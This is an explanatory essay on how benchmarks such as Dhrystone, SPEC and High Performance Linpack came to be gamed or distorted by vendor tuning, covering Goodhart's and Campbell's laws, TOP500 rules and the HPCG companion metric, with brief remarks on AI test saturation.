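# How long-lived single-number benchmarks are captured: Linpack, SPEC, ImageNet and the tests now used for AI

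## What is a single-number benchmark, and what does it mean for one to be captured?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machines, programs or methods. A single-number benchmark reports each result as one figure and ranks entrants by it. Some have been used for years or decades, including High Performance Linpack (HPL) for supercomputers, the SPEC suites for processors and ImageNet for image recognition. AI companies now compete on similar tests. The usual worry is that entrants learn to raise the number without improving what it was meant to measure, or that they improve only what the test covers and neglect the rest.

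A small program called Dhrystone shows how this can happen. Reinhold Weicker, an engineer at Siemens, published it in 1984 to stand in for ordinary systems software. It repeats a loop of arithmetic, string copying and subroutine calls, in proportions Weicker considered typical. The loop does no useful work, and the raw result is the number of passes per second. Around 1985 a group at the computer maker Intergraph ran it on a VAX 11/780, which the industry rated at one MIPS (a million instructions per second), and got 1,757 passes per second. Vendors then began dividing their own results by 1,757 and advertising the answer as "MIPS".

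Milton Barber, who ran a compiler company, analysed one of these figures in *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited* (1992). A vendor had used his compiler to produce it. With only local optimisation, each pass through the loop took 680 machine instructions. Keeping variables in the processor's registers cut that to 461, a standard set of wider optimisations to 407, and full optimisation with inlining to 297. Inlining replaces a call to a subroutine with the body of the subroutine. Weicker had included the calls on purpose, because real programs are full of them. With the calls gone and no input data to read, the compiler could work out much of the program in advance, and Barber noted that a perfect compiler would leave nothing to execute.

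Without changing the hardware, a vendor could "dial up" almost any MIPS figure, as Barber put it, possibly one well above the rate at which the processor could issue instructions. Ten years later, the chip designer ARM measured the effect on one of its own processors. *Benchmarking in context* (York, 2002) reported that, with the same processor and compiler, the highest figure was about three times the lowest, although some of the settings compared broke Weicker's rules.

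### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has a workload, a metric, a set of rules and a publisher. Dhrystone's workload is the loop, and its metric is the formula that turns a run into a number, passes per second divided by 1,757. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly describes AI metrics as mathematical functions that can summarize a model's performance on many tasks in a single score. It also warns evaluators not to confuse the metric with the quality they set out to measure, because they can then no longer ask whether the metric is any good.

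A benchmark's rules set out what a tester may do, and Dhrystone's came late. In a Usenet discussion of the program's flaws, Eugene Miya of NASA's Ames Research Center quoted the programmer Walter Bright, who said that the Datalight C compiler deleted much of Dhrystone, and did so correctly, because many of its statements served no purpose. Weicker (1988), in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, responded with a second version designed to leave compilers less to delete. He also added rules that required testers to compile the program's files separately and barred them from inlining its procedures. Testers could still use other optimisations if they reported them.

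Dhrystone barely had a publisher. A programmer named Rick Richardson posted results on Usenet, but nobody certified them, and vendors quoted their own. York counts it as an advantage that anyone could run the program and cite a figure without a lengthy approval process, and as a drawback that customers had to trust whatever the seller chose to quote. A consortium of vendors can act as publisher, as SPEC did for processors, but its members have products to sell. SPEC's *Building A Great Benchmark* (2016) lists marketing first among the purposes of benchmarks.

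Dixit, who worked at IBM, writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that there was general agreement that one number is not the best summary of a suite of tests, but that "pressures exist" which force one anyway. Decision makers want a single figure, and the press is reluctant to print full results with the configurations behind them. A buyer with ten columns of results for each of ten workstations cannot rank them without first deciding how much each column matters, and a composite score spares the buyer that decision. A funding agency that has to justify a grant or a purchase to outsiders is in a similar position.

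A benchmark's flaws also have to be weighed against those of the alternatives. Weicker (1989), in *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance*, conceded that his program was imperfect and that its success was a danger because people might tune compilers and hardware to it. He still thought its ratings were probably better than the MIPS figures then in circulation, which often had no reproducible derivation. In 2002 ARM advised against using Dhrystone to evaluate processors but kept supplying the figure because, as York admits, customers still occasionally asked for it.

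### Goodhart, Campbell and the meaning of capture

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it in a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first reference to the law. He was thinking of central banks, which targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily, only for the relationship to break down. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

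Campbell's law is named after Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes. In its 1979 wording, the law holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Koretz and Béguin (2010) quote this wording in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* and add that the law alone is no reason to give up on measurement. A system of targets can do more good than harm even with some distortion.

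"Metric capture" has no settled meaning in this literature, and related terms are not much clearer. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that ambiguous terms have hidden real differences between failures, and they separate four mechanisms. First, people who select on an imperfect measure also select for its errors. Second, they may push the measure to extremes where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Third, they may intervene in a way that breaks the causal link between the measure and the goal. Fourth, someone with different goals may work against the measure.

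The first of these doesn't require anyone to behave badly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a score is true quality plus random error. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, the best estimate for a system that scores 20 points above average is that it is truly 10 points better than average. In general, the best estimate of the true lead is the observed lead multiplied by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. The top scorer on any noisy test is therefore likely to lose some of its lead on a second test, so a small drop is weak evidence of any other cause.

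Metric capture, as the term is used here, is the state in which the people under test shape their work, or the test's rules, around the number, until the number no longer tracks what it stood for or until it decides what they build. It has two components:

- **Score inflation** is the part of a gain in score that does not appear on a fresh test of the same quality.
- **Priority shift** is a change in what an industry or field builds or studies because the benchmark rewards it.

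Both are already present in Campbell's sentence, which speaks of a corrupted indicator and of a distorted process. Goodhart's law covers only the indicator.

Inflation and a priority shift can each occur without the other. Suppose a benchmark times a fixed arithmetic program, and a chip company's compiler team modifies the compiler to recognise that program and skip half the work. The score doubles, but no other arithmetic program runs faster, so the gain is inflated. The chip designers carry on as before, so priorities have not shifted. Now suppose the company instead moves its engineers from the memory system to the arithmetic unit, because the benchmark contains only arithmetic. The next chip does arithmetic twice as fast, on the benchmark and on any new arithmetic program, so none of the gain is inflated. But customers whose programs spend their time waiting for memory get nothing, and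 the engineers who might have helped them are working on arithmetic.

The second half of this example depends on how the company labels the score. The gain is real if the company advertises "arithmetic speed". If it advertises "computer speed", part of the gain would vanish on a new test of computer speed, which would include programs that wait for memory. Barber's complaint about Dhrystone was largely of this kind. He had no objection to the optimisations, which are useful in real programs, but he objected to vendors calling the result MIPS because that implied it was a property of the machine.

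Koretz and Béguin, who study school examinations, describe this more exactly using two weights. The test weight of each thing a test touches is how much the total score moves when performance on that thing changes (formally, a partial derivative). Its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Problems arise where the two differ. York found that a few string and memory-copying functions took between 21 and 65 percent of Dhrystone's running time on ARM's processor, depending on the settings. He says most embedded applications make little use of such library functions. Speeding up string copying therefore improves a Dhrystone score far more than it helps most of those applications.

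Koretz and Béguin describe two ways teachers can exploit such a mismatch. In the first, which they call reallocation, teachers move lesson time from untested topics to heavily tested ones. Pupils do improve on the tested topics, but their total score no longer represents the whole subject. In the second, teachers coach pupils on incidental features of the test. One preparation book for a Massachusetts examination noted that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who follows that advice may score well on these questions without knowing the theorem. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws a parallel with AI benchmarks, which may come to measure familiarity with their own structure.

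### Signs of capture

The most direct sign of capture is a gap between results on the old test and on a fresh one. Education researchers compare gains on a high-stakes exam with gains on an audit test, a low-stakes test that covers similar material. If scores rise by 12 points on the first and 4 on the second, on a common scale, inflation is one possible explanation for the 8-point difference. Koretz and Béguin list several other complications, including that the two tests seldom share a scale and that pupils who know the audit does not count may not try. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* raises a different objection in a dispute over Texas, where scores had risen faster on the state test than on the national one. It finds this unsurprising because the state test followed the state curriculum. This is a fair objection, and it means that a fresh test is good evidence only to the extent that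 it measures the same quality as the old one.

A companion metric is a second published number meant to expose what the first one misses. A different ranking on it points more towards priority shift. A machine that ranks first on the original list and fortieth on the companion list was probably built with the original list in mind, or for customers whose work resembles that benchmark. One pair of rankings isn't enough to tell which, but it helps to know whether the two lists diverged after the original became important.

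York quotes a defence of inflated Dhrystone scores from Ian Walsh of MIPS Technologies, a rival chip designer, who said that "everyone knows the same tricks" and that this made the benchmark fair again. Vendors would keep the same ranking if they all inflated their scores by the same factor, but York replied that not all of them used the tricks. Even if they had, the scores would still have misled anyone who compared a new machine with an old one, and dividing by the VAX's score encourages that comparison.

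Gains concentrated in one component are easier to spot, as long as the publisher releases the component scores. If one of ten programs, each with a score of 1, becomes ten times faster, the simple average rises from 1 to 1.9, and a buyer who sees only the average might think the whole machine is nearly twice as fast. A higher clock speed would normally raise most of the ten scores. According to Dixit, two small numerical programs had an outsized influence on SPEC's first composite score, from 1989. Concentrated gains are a reason to look closer, but they don't prove capture, because a real advance can also be narrow.

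The sign of capture that is hardest to explain away is a design that makes sense only for the test. Weicker passed on reports that some C compilers had what he called a "Dhrystone switch", an option that made assumptions about the length and position of strings in memory. These assumptions were true of Dhrystone but could make other programs fail. He could not confirm the reports because he did not have access to all the compilers. York describes a milder form, in which a vendor adapts the standard library to Dhrystone at the risk of slowing typical code. This kind of evidence also takes the most work to collect, because someone has to read the code the compiler produced, as Weicker urged serious evaluators to do.

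### Why fast progress is not a sign

These signs don't include a steep rise in scores, because real improvement produces one too. Some processors of the late 1980s, including AMD's 29000 and Intel's 80960, had an instruction that checked a whole word of memory for the zero byte that ends a string in C. This helped them on Dhrystone, perhaps more than it should have, since Dhrystone's strings are longer than average. Weicker nevertheless thought the instruction perfectly legitimate. It was designed for handling strings, which editors and command interpreters do all the time.

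Barber made a stronger version of the argument about matrix300, one of the two programs behind Dixit's complaint. Matrix300 spent most of its time waiting for memory until the software company Kuck & Associates found a way to reorder loops like those in the program, so that data arrived in blocks that fit in the processor's fast cache. Scores jumped, and many people called it cheating. Barber thought they should have welcomed the technique as they would a chip with a bigger cache, because it let workstations solve a wide class of numerical problems efficiently for the first time. He also reported that, on the twenty programs in SPEC's 1992 suite, the best available optimisation beat basic optimisation by 15 to 327 percent, and by more than 50 percent on eighteen of them. These figures do not quite prove his point about software in general, because Barber sold compilers and the twenty programs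 were themselves benchmarks that compiler writers had every reason to study. But running the same compiler on other programs with the same pattern of memory use would test his claim about matrix300.

AI test scores are now ambiguous in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that tests designed to stay difficult for years can reach their ceiling within months. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, while human experts scored around 90. Later models closed that gap, but they could have done so equally fast by learning the subjects or by memorising the answers, and it takes new questions to tell which they did.

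## How is a Linpack score produced, and how much of it is tuning?

High Performance Linpack (HPL) measures how fast a computer solves one very large set of simultaneous linear equations. The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers by the result since 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition, subtraction or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

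### The calculation

The equations have the form Ax = b, where A is an N by N matrix of known coefficients, b is a column of N known values, and x holds the N unknowns. N is the order of the system. The matrix is dense, meaning that practically all its coefficients are nonzero, so the solver cannot skip any of them.

HPL solves the system by LU factorisation with partial pivoting, a systematic form of the elimination that schools teach. Take the equations 2x + 3y = 8 and 4x + 2y = 8. Pivoting moves the row with the largest coefficient in the first column, here 4, to the top. Subtracting half of that row from the other removes x and leaves 2y = 4. So y = 2, and the top row gives x = 1. The swap keeps every multiplier at or below 1, which limits the growth of rounding errors. The program stores the multipliers in one triangular matrix, L, and the reduced equations in another, U.

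When n equations remain, removing one unknown changes about n² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up 2n² for every n from N down to 1 gives about (2/3)N³ operations. The score, Rmax, is this number (plus smaller terms that grow as N²) divided by the running time. Nobody counts the operations the processors perform; the count comes from the formula, so the score depends on N and the running time.

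A supercomputer has to share the work among thousands of processors. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done on Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The program cuts the matrix into blocks and distributes them across a grid of processes. In each round, one column of processes factorises the leftmost block of columns, called the panel, and broadcasts it to the others. The processes then swap rows for pivoting, solve a small triangular system, and update the rest of the matrix with a large matrix multiplication. The next round repeats these steps on the smaller remaining matrix. For large N, the multiplications make up nearly all the arithmetic.

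### Why a larger problem gives a better score

The benchmark began with a fixed 100-by-100 matrix, went up to 1000-by-1000 and now has no size limit (Dongarra and Heroux, 2013, *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*). If the size were still fixed at 1000-by-1000, the benchmark would measure little except delays on a machine as fast as LineShine. Solving a system of 1,000 equations takes about 667 million operations, which LineShine's processors could finish in 0.3 nanoseconds at their HPL speed. A single hop across its network takes 1.07 microseconds, about 3,500 times as long (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*).

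Lifting the limit also let each entrant choose the N that suits its machine, usually the largest that fits in memory. A run does (2/3)N³ operations on a matrix of 8N² bytes, since each coefficient takes 8 bytes. That is N/12 operations per byte, or 83 for N = 1,000 and 1.7 million for N = 20 million.

With N = 20 million, the matrix has 4 × 10¹⁴ coefficients and fills 3.2 petabytes. Solving the system takes 5.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about 89 minutes on a machine that sustains one exaflop.

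Larger problems score higher mostly because communication takes up a smaller share of the run. The arithmetic grows roughly as N³, while the data that processes exchange grows roughly as N². Suppose a run spends 60 minutes on arithmetic and 40 minutes on messages, with no overlap, so the processors calculate 60 percent of the time. Doubling N on the same hardware multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the messages by four, to 480 and 160 minutes, which raises the share to 75 percent. Doubling N again raises it to 86 percent.

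Memory and time limit the problem size, N. The June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives N for each machine, which can be used to calculate the size of the matrix and the length of the run.

| Machine | N (millions) | Matrix (petabytes) | Run (hours) | Rmax (petaflops) | Rpeak (petaflops) | Rmax/Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 37.6 | 11.3 | 4.5 | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% |
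| El Capitan | 24.8 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% |
| Frontier | 24.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% |
| Aurora | 28.8 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster | 22.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% |
| Fugaku | 21.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 442 | 537 | 82% |

The matrix for LineShine's run filled most of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The run used about 180 to 190 megawatt-hours of electricity, based on the 40 to 42 megawatts that Dongarra reports. Runs like this also keep everyone else off the machine. Goto and colleagues made no further full-system submissions for Aurora after November 2024, because the machine's time went to scientific work.

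Rpeak, in the second-to-last column, is the hardware's theoretical maximum speed. LineShine's Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops is 80 percent of its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflops. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, attributes part of this efficiency to the absence of separate graphics processors (GPUs), because LineShine loses no time copying data between them and the main processors.

### What the operators tune

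After choosing N, whoever runs the benchmark chooses the width of the blocks, which matters because fetching a coefficient from memory is slow. A program that removed one unknown at a time would fetch every remaining coefficient for just two operations. With blocks 384 columns wide, as on Aurora, it does 768 operations for each coefficient it fetches. Wider blocks save more fetching, but the time to factorise a panel grows with the square of its width, and the other processes may have to wait for it. Goto and colleagues used the widest blocks that fitted in the GPUs' memory.

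The shape of the process grid determines which processes must communicate. Processes in the same column work on a panel together and must communicate to choose each pivot, while the broadcast travels along the rows. Aurora's grid had 162 rows and 342 columns, which gives one process for each of the six GPUs in 9,234 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). The team chose this shape to keep arithmetic the bottleneck for as long as possible. Late in the run, the remaining matrix is small, so row swaps take longer than multiplications and the speed drops.

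Operators can hide some of this delay by communicating and calculating at the same time. HPL has settings for how many rounds may overlap, how panels are broadcast and how they are factorised, as *Simulation-based Optimization and Sensibility Analysis of MPI Applications* (2021) explains. Manufacturers go further and rewrite the program. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, that spreads the panel factorisation over many processor threads, lets processes take turns on the same cores, and overlaps more of the communication with computation.

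The matrix multiplication usually comes from a library by the chip's manufacturer. Intel's engineers modified theirs for Aurora. The library can make a large difference to speed. Dongarra reports that multiplication code written for LineShine's processors ran 1.11 to 1.75 times as fast as the vendor's. But a record can also be set with open-source software. According to Lockwood, LineShine's HPL run used the open-source packages OpenBLAS and OpenMPI, with a custom driver for the network.

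Some of this work helps other programs and some probably does not. Faster matrix multiplication benefits any program that multiplies large dense matrices. On Aurora, however, the team also reserved one network card per processor for row swaps and the other three for broadcasts, a division that suits HPL's traffic. Any gain from that setting inflates the score for a buyer who reads Rmax as general speed. Goto and colleagues offer broader lessons, such as keeping data close to the processor that needs it, as working hypotheses that may carry over to other systems.

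### How much tuning adds

Goto and colleagues could not say how much each choice contributed, because they had too little time on the full machine to run controlled comparisons. Another way to estimate the effect of tuning is to compare repeated entries from the same machine, but most of the recent ones also used more hardware.

Aurora's score rose 73 percent, from 0.585 exaflops in November 2023 to 1.012 in May 2024, but the number of nodes rose 70 percent, so the score per node rose only about 2 percent. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, first scored 415 petaflops on 152,064 nodes, which Dongarra gives as 96 percent of the system. It now scores 442 petaflops on the whole machine, again a gain of about 2 percent per node. JUPITER Booster, in Germany, reached exactly one exaflop only when it was fully installed, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

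El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, improved its score in 2025, probably more through extra hardware than tuning. It scored 1.742 exaflops in insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), a report on the June 2025 list, and 1.809 when its operators measured it again for November, a gain of 3.8 percent. Dongarra's comparison table gives its peak as 2.74 exaflops, and the November list gives 2.82. If 2.74 is the earlier figure, as seems likely, extra hardware accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

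These small gains understate the effect of tuning, because experts had already tuned the first entries. Comparing similar machines run by different teams suggests that tuning can matter much more. The data from Meuer and colleagues include three machines built around the same GPU, NVIDIA's H200. Maximus-02 in Buffalo reaches 45 percent of its Rpeak, ISEG2 in Amsterdam 60 percent and ABCI 3.0 in Kashiwa 80 percent. Some of this spread comes from differences in Rpeak. ISEG2's Rpeak per core is 24 percent higher than ABCI's, perhaps because the two sites assumed different clock speeds. Rmax per core doesn't depend on Rpeak, and by that measure ABCI is still 45 percent faster than Maximus-02. The machines also differ in their main processors and networks, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

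Aurora's low share of peak has a similar complication. Goto and colleagues explain that Rpeak includes the main processors' FP64 arithmetic, although they reserved those processors for factorising panels and coordinating the run, and used the GPUs for the large matrix multiplications. Aurora's listed core count of 9,264,128 is also exactly 872 for each of its 10,624 nodes, but only 9,234 nodes took part. If Rpeak also covers all 10,624, the nodes used reached about 59 percent of their peak instead of 51.

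### What the rules forbid

Entrants may rewrite the program but not change the method. The TOP500 (2026) rules for the November 2026 list require LU factorisation with partial pivoting and (2/3)N³ operations, plus lower-order terms, in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). Three techniques named in the rules break this requirement.

Strassen's fast matrix multiplication method splits each matrix into quarters and multiplies them using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. A program can apply the method again within each block. Five levels remove almost half of the multiplications but require some extra additions. Because the score is based on (2/3)N³ operations regardless of how many the program performs, the same hardware could appear almost twice as fast.

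**Lower precision with refinement.** A machine can get a rough x much faster by factorising the matrix in 16-bit arithmetic. It then calculates in 64 bits how far Ax is from b, solves for a correction, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as an ordinary 64-bit solution. HPL bans this technique, but a separate benchmark called HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, allows it. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times its HPL score. LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its HPL score, and comes fourth. These ratios are only a rough guide to what the technique would add to HPL, because HPL-MxP uses a different kind of matrix and skips the pivoting. Still, the ban clearly affects who comes first. It excludes a legitimate way of solving equations so that Rmax remains a measure of 64-bit speed that people can compare across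 machines.

**Emulation with integers.** Chips designed for AI do 8-bit arithmetic far faster than 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), and a program can emulate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many 8-bit operations. This works like long multiplication. To calculate 47 × 86, one multiplies single digits (4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6), shifts each product to its proper place and adds them to get 4,042. The Ozaki scheme similarly splits each matrix into slices, multiplies the slices and adds the products. One version needs seven or eight slices per matrix to preserve 64-bit accuracy. For NVIDIA's Rubin chip, *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) quotes 33 teraflops for native FP64 and 200 teraflops for emulated matrix multiplication. HPL consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so emulation could raise HPL scores several times over.

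Whether that gain would be inflated depends on how many other programs could share it. Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA's rival AMD, estimate that workloads suited to emulation make up less than 10 percent of scientific computing. In their tests, the emulated products closely matched the native ones for ordinary matrices but differed from them when the entries varied enormously in scale. Emulation also needed up to three times as much memory. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that emulation can replace 64-bit hardware much more widely, because in many programs the processor mostly waits for memory, and emulation only has to be fast enough that memory remains the limit. Świrydowicz and colleagues answer that new chips have so little native FP64 throughput relative to their memory speed that arithmetic would become the limit in many of these programs, and that emulation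 cannot help those whose arithmetic isn't matrix multiplication.

Pressure on this rule is likely to grow. According to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025), the advantage of 8-bit integer arithmetic over FP64 rose from about 30-fold to more than 100-fold between two generations of NVIDIA chips. The rule also mentions only integer arithmetic, while newer versions of the Ozaki scheme use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The general requirement for 64-bit operations presumably excludes those too, though not explicitly.

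TOP500 also disqualifies any system designed specifically for Linpack or having "as its major purpose the goal of a high TOP500 ranking". Systems must remain available for an extended period, so a company cannot temporarily connect its stock, submit a score and then ship the parts to customers. Machines at a manufacturer's own sites may make up at most 5 percent of its total installed performance, which prevents it from filling the list with unsold computers.

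### How TOP500 checks entries

Anyone with the matrix can check a solution by substituting it into the equations. This catches wrong answers but doesn't detect forbidden methods, because a solution refined from 16-bit arithmetic also passes. TOP500 therefore relies largely on what entrants report. It compares different sources and contacts the sites of a random sample of the 500 systems to verify the details. It also reserves the right to verify Linpack results independently and to remove any entry without giving a reason.

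A machine's purpose is harder to verify than its speed. Dongarra argues that LineShine is more than a Linpack machine. He points to 14 submissions, six of them finalists, for the Gordon Bell prizes, which reward scientific computing. Dongarra also co-authors the list and receives entrants' Linpack results.

All three bans on techniques remained in force for the November 2026 list. ISC High Performance's *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that the list's founders had handed it over in June to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. A steering committee now oversees the transition, and a technical committee will produce the list. Lockwood notes that the new governing group has no representative from China, whose machine leads the ranking. The steering committee's new members include Satoshi Matsuoka. Świrydowicz and colleagues cite a series of his papers as the source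 of the claim that 8-bit emulation can replace native FP64 across scientific computing.

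## Did the TOP500 list change which supercomputers were built?

A high Linpack score shows that a machine can multiply large dense matrices quickly in 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific programs need. The more serious criticism of the TOP500 list is that it led laboratories to buy machines that suited Linpack but served their own programs less well. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, made a version of this criticism in 2013 with Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories.

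Dongarra and Heroux argue that in the early 1990s HPL ranked machines much as full-scale applications did, so vendors who chased a better score also made applications faster. By 2013 the two rankings matched less closely, especially for programs that solve differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or pressure change across space and time. Designing for HPL could now lead to choices that were "wrong for the real application mix", or add parts that applications did not need. Dongarra and Heroux expected the gap to grow, and warned that the fastest route to an exaflop on HPL might produce a machine that scientists would find very unattractive.

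The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) observed that Linpack represents programs that make modest demands on memory and on the network, and that such programs run well on clusters of ordinary commercial processors. It added that manufacturers designed those processors for business and personal computing. So those markets were shaping the hardware scientists could afford, regardless of what the list rewarded, which makes it harder to attribute a particular design to the list.

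### Two patterns of work, and Titan

Dongarra and Heroux trace the divergence to two patterns of work. In Type 1 patterns, such as dense matrix multiplication, a processor reads data in long consecutive runs and does many operations on each number, so it can fetch the next batch while it calculates. Type 2 patterns involve little arithmetic per number, read from scattered places in memory, and often need one result before the next calculation can start. For example, updating the temperature at one point of a simulated metal block from its six neighbours requires reading seven numbers for roughly seven operations. Most applications mix the two patterns, but HPL tests only Type 1.

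GPUs widened the gap because they are far better than ordinary processors at Type 1 work but have less of an advantage at Type 2. Dongarra and Heroux use Titan, at Oak Ridge, as their example. It took first place in November 2012 with 17.59 petaflops, according to insideHPC's *New TOP500 List is Full of Surprises* (2012). Each of its 18,688 nodes had a 16-core AMD processor with 32 gigabytes of memory and an NVIDIA GPU with 6 gigabytes. During the HPL run, the GPUs held all the data and did all the floating-point arithmetic, so the run used less than a sixth of the machine's memory. Scientific programs newly moved to Titan typically ran on the AMD processors instead and sent selected pieces to the GPUs.

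This shows that Titan's score reflected hardware that many programs barely used at first, but not that Oak Ridge should have bought a different machine. Dongarra and Heroux mention that researchers were redesigning applications so that more of their work followed Type 1 patterns. If they succeeded, Titan's score was an early sign of the performance its users would later get. But the researchers may have rewritten their programs because the laboratories had bought GPUs, in which case the list could have influenced the software too.

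### HPCG

Dongarra and Heroux proposed a companion metric, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). Like HPL, it solves Ax = b, but its matrix is sparse, meaning that almost all of its entries are zero. For example, dividing a block of metal into a million points gives a million equations, each with only seven unknowns, one for the point and six for its neighbours.

The conjugate gradient method starts with a guess at x and improves it in steps. Each step multiplies the sparse matrix by a vector, adds up contributions from every processor into one sum, and moves the guess in a direction calculated from the remaining error and the previous direction. HPCG also applies a preconditioner, an approximate solution that takes little computation and reduces the number of steps needed. The preconditioner goes through the unknowns forwards and then backwards, updating each from the latest values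 of its neighbours, so some updates cannot start until others finish.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of the multiplication. Each stored coefficient takes 8 bytes, plus typically 4 to record its column, and is used for only two operations. A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second from memory can therefore reach at most 0.5 teraflops on this step, even if its arithmetic units could reach 60.

The 2013 proposal lets testers change how the program stores the matrix, but they may not use the matrix's regular pattern or symmetry to store less of it. Such shortcuts would raise the score without helping applications whose matrices are irregular. Dongarra and Heroux also wanted to avoid a flaw in an older conjugate gradient test from NASA. That test scattered its coefficients at random, so the best way to divide the work was one that no physical problem would call for.

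They wanted to keep HPL, which they still valued as a historical record, a stress test and a way to interest the public. HPCG became a second ranking. The table shows the leading machines in the June results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), with the ratio of the two scores added.

| Machine | HPL rank | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG rank | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG/HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 2,198 | 1 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
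| El Capitan | 2 | 1,809 | 2 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 442 | 3 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 3 | 1,353 | 4 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| HPC7 | 6 | 572 | 5 | 5.95 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 4 | 1,012 | 6 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| LUMI | 11 | 380 | 7 | 4.59 | 1.2% |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 135 | 8 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

The HPL and HPCG rankings agree more than the 2013 critique might suggest. Among the top ten machines on HPCG, the rank correlation with HPL is about 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of this agreement arises because machines with more processors tend to score higher on both tests.

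The ratio in the last column largely removes the effect of size. LineShine, which has no GPUs, gets 1.0 percent, the same as El Capitan and Frontier, which have them. Fugaku also has no GPUs but reaches 3.6 percent. The ratio therefore depends more on how fast a machine's memory and network are relative to its arithmetic than on whether it has accelerators, despite what the Titan example might suggest.

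A high ratio doesn't prove that a machine is better, however. Fugaku and El Capitan have nearly the same listed power consumption, at 29.9 and 29.7 megawatts, but El Capitan has the higher HPCG score. Per megawatt, El Capitan delivers 0.59 petaflops on HPCG, Frontier 0.57 and Fugaku 0.54. Fugaku is several years older, so a new machine of the same kind might beat all three, and the power figures come from HPL runs rather than HPCG runs. Still, six of the eight machines in the table rely on GPUs, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that GPUs were good for little besides HPL.

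A machine can also have a higher ratio because it performs worse on HPL. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, uses NVIDIA's B200, a GPU designed mainly for AI. Its ratio of 2.8 percent is probably due partly to fast memory and partly to relatively low 64-bit arithmetic performance.

### Who stays out, and what the other lists add

Three of the ten fastest machines on HPL are missing from the HPCG top ten. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) confirms that one of them, Germany's JUPITER Booster, has not submitted a result. The other two are Eagle, which belongs to Microsoft, and HPC6, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni. HPC6 has the same design as Frontier, and with Frontier's ratio of HPCG to HPL performance it would score about 5 petaflops on HPCG and rank seventh, so Eni probably did not submit a result either.

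JUPITER's operators don't appear to be hiding a poor HPCG score. The machine uses NVIDIA's GH200 chip, as do Alps in Switzerland and a new Korean machine called Hangang. Alps's HPCG score is 0.8 percent of its HPL score. Hangang entered the November list with 342.6 petaflops on HPL and 4.29 on HPCG, or 1.3 percent, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). At these ratios JUPITER would score between 8 and 13 petaflops on HPCG, enough for fifth place, which is also its rank on HPL.

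The Green500 ranks the same machines by HPL speed per watt. Its June leader, KAIROS in Toulouse, achieves 73.3 gigaflops per watt but is only 445th on the main list. All of the Green500's top ten use GPUs or chips with a GPU built in. The ranking is useful to anyone who pays for a supercomputer's electricity, but it still rewards fast dense matrix multiplication and does not measure the weakness that Dongarra and Heroux described.

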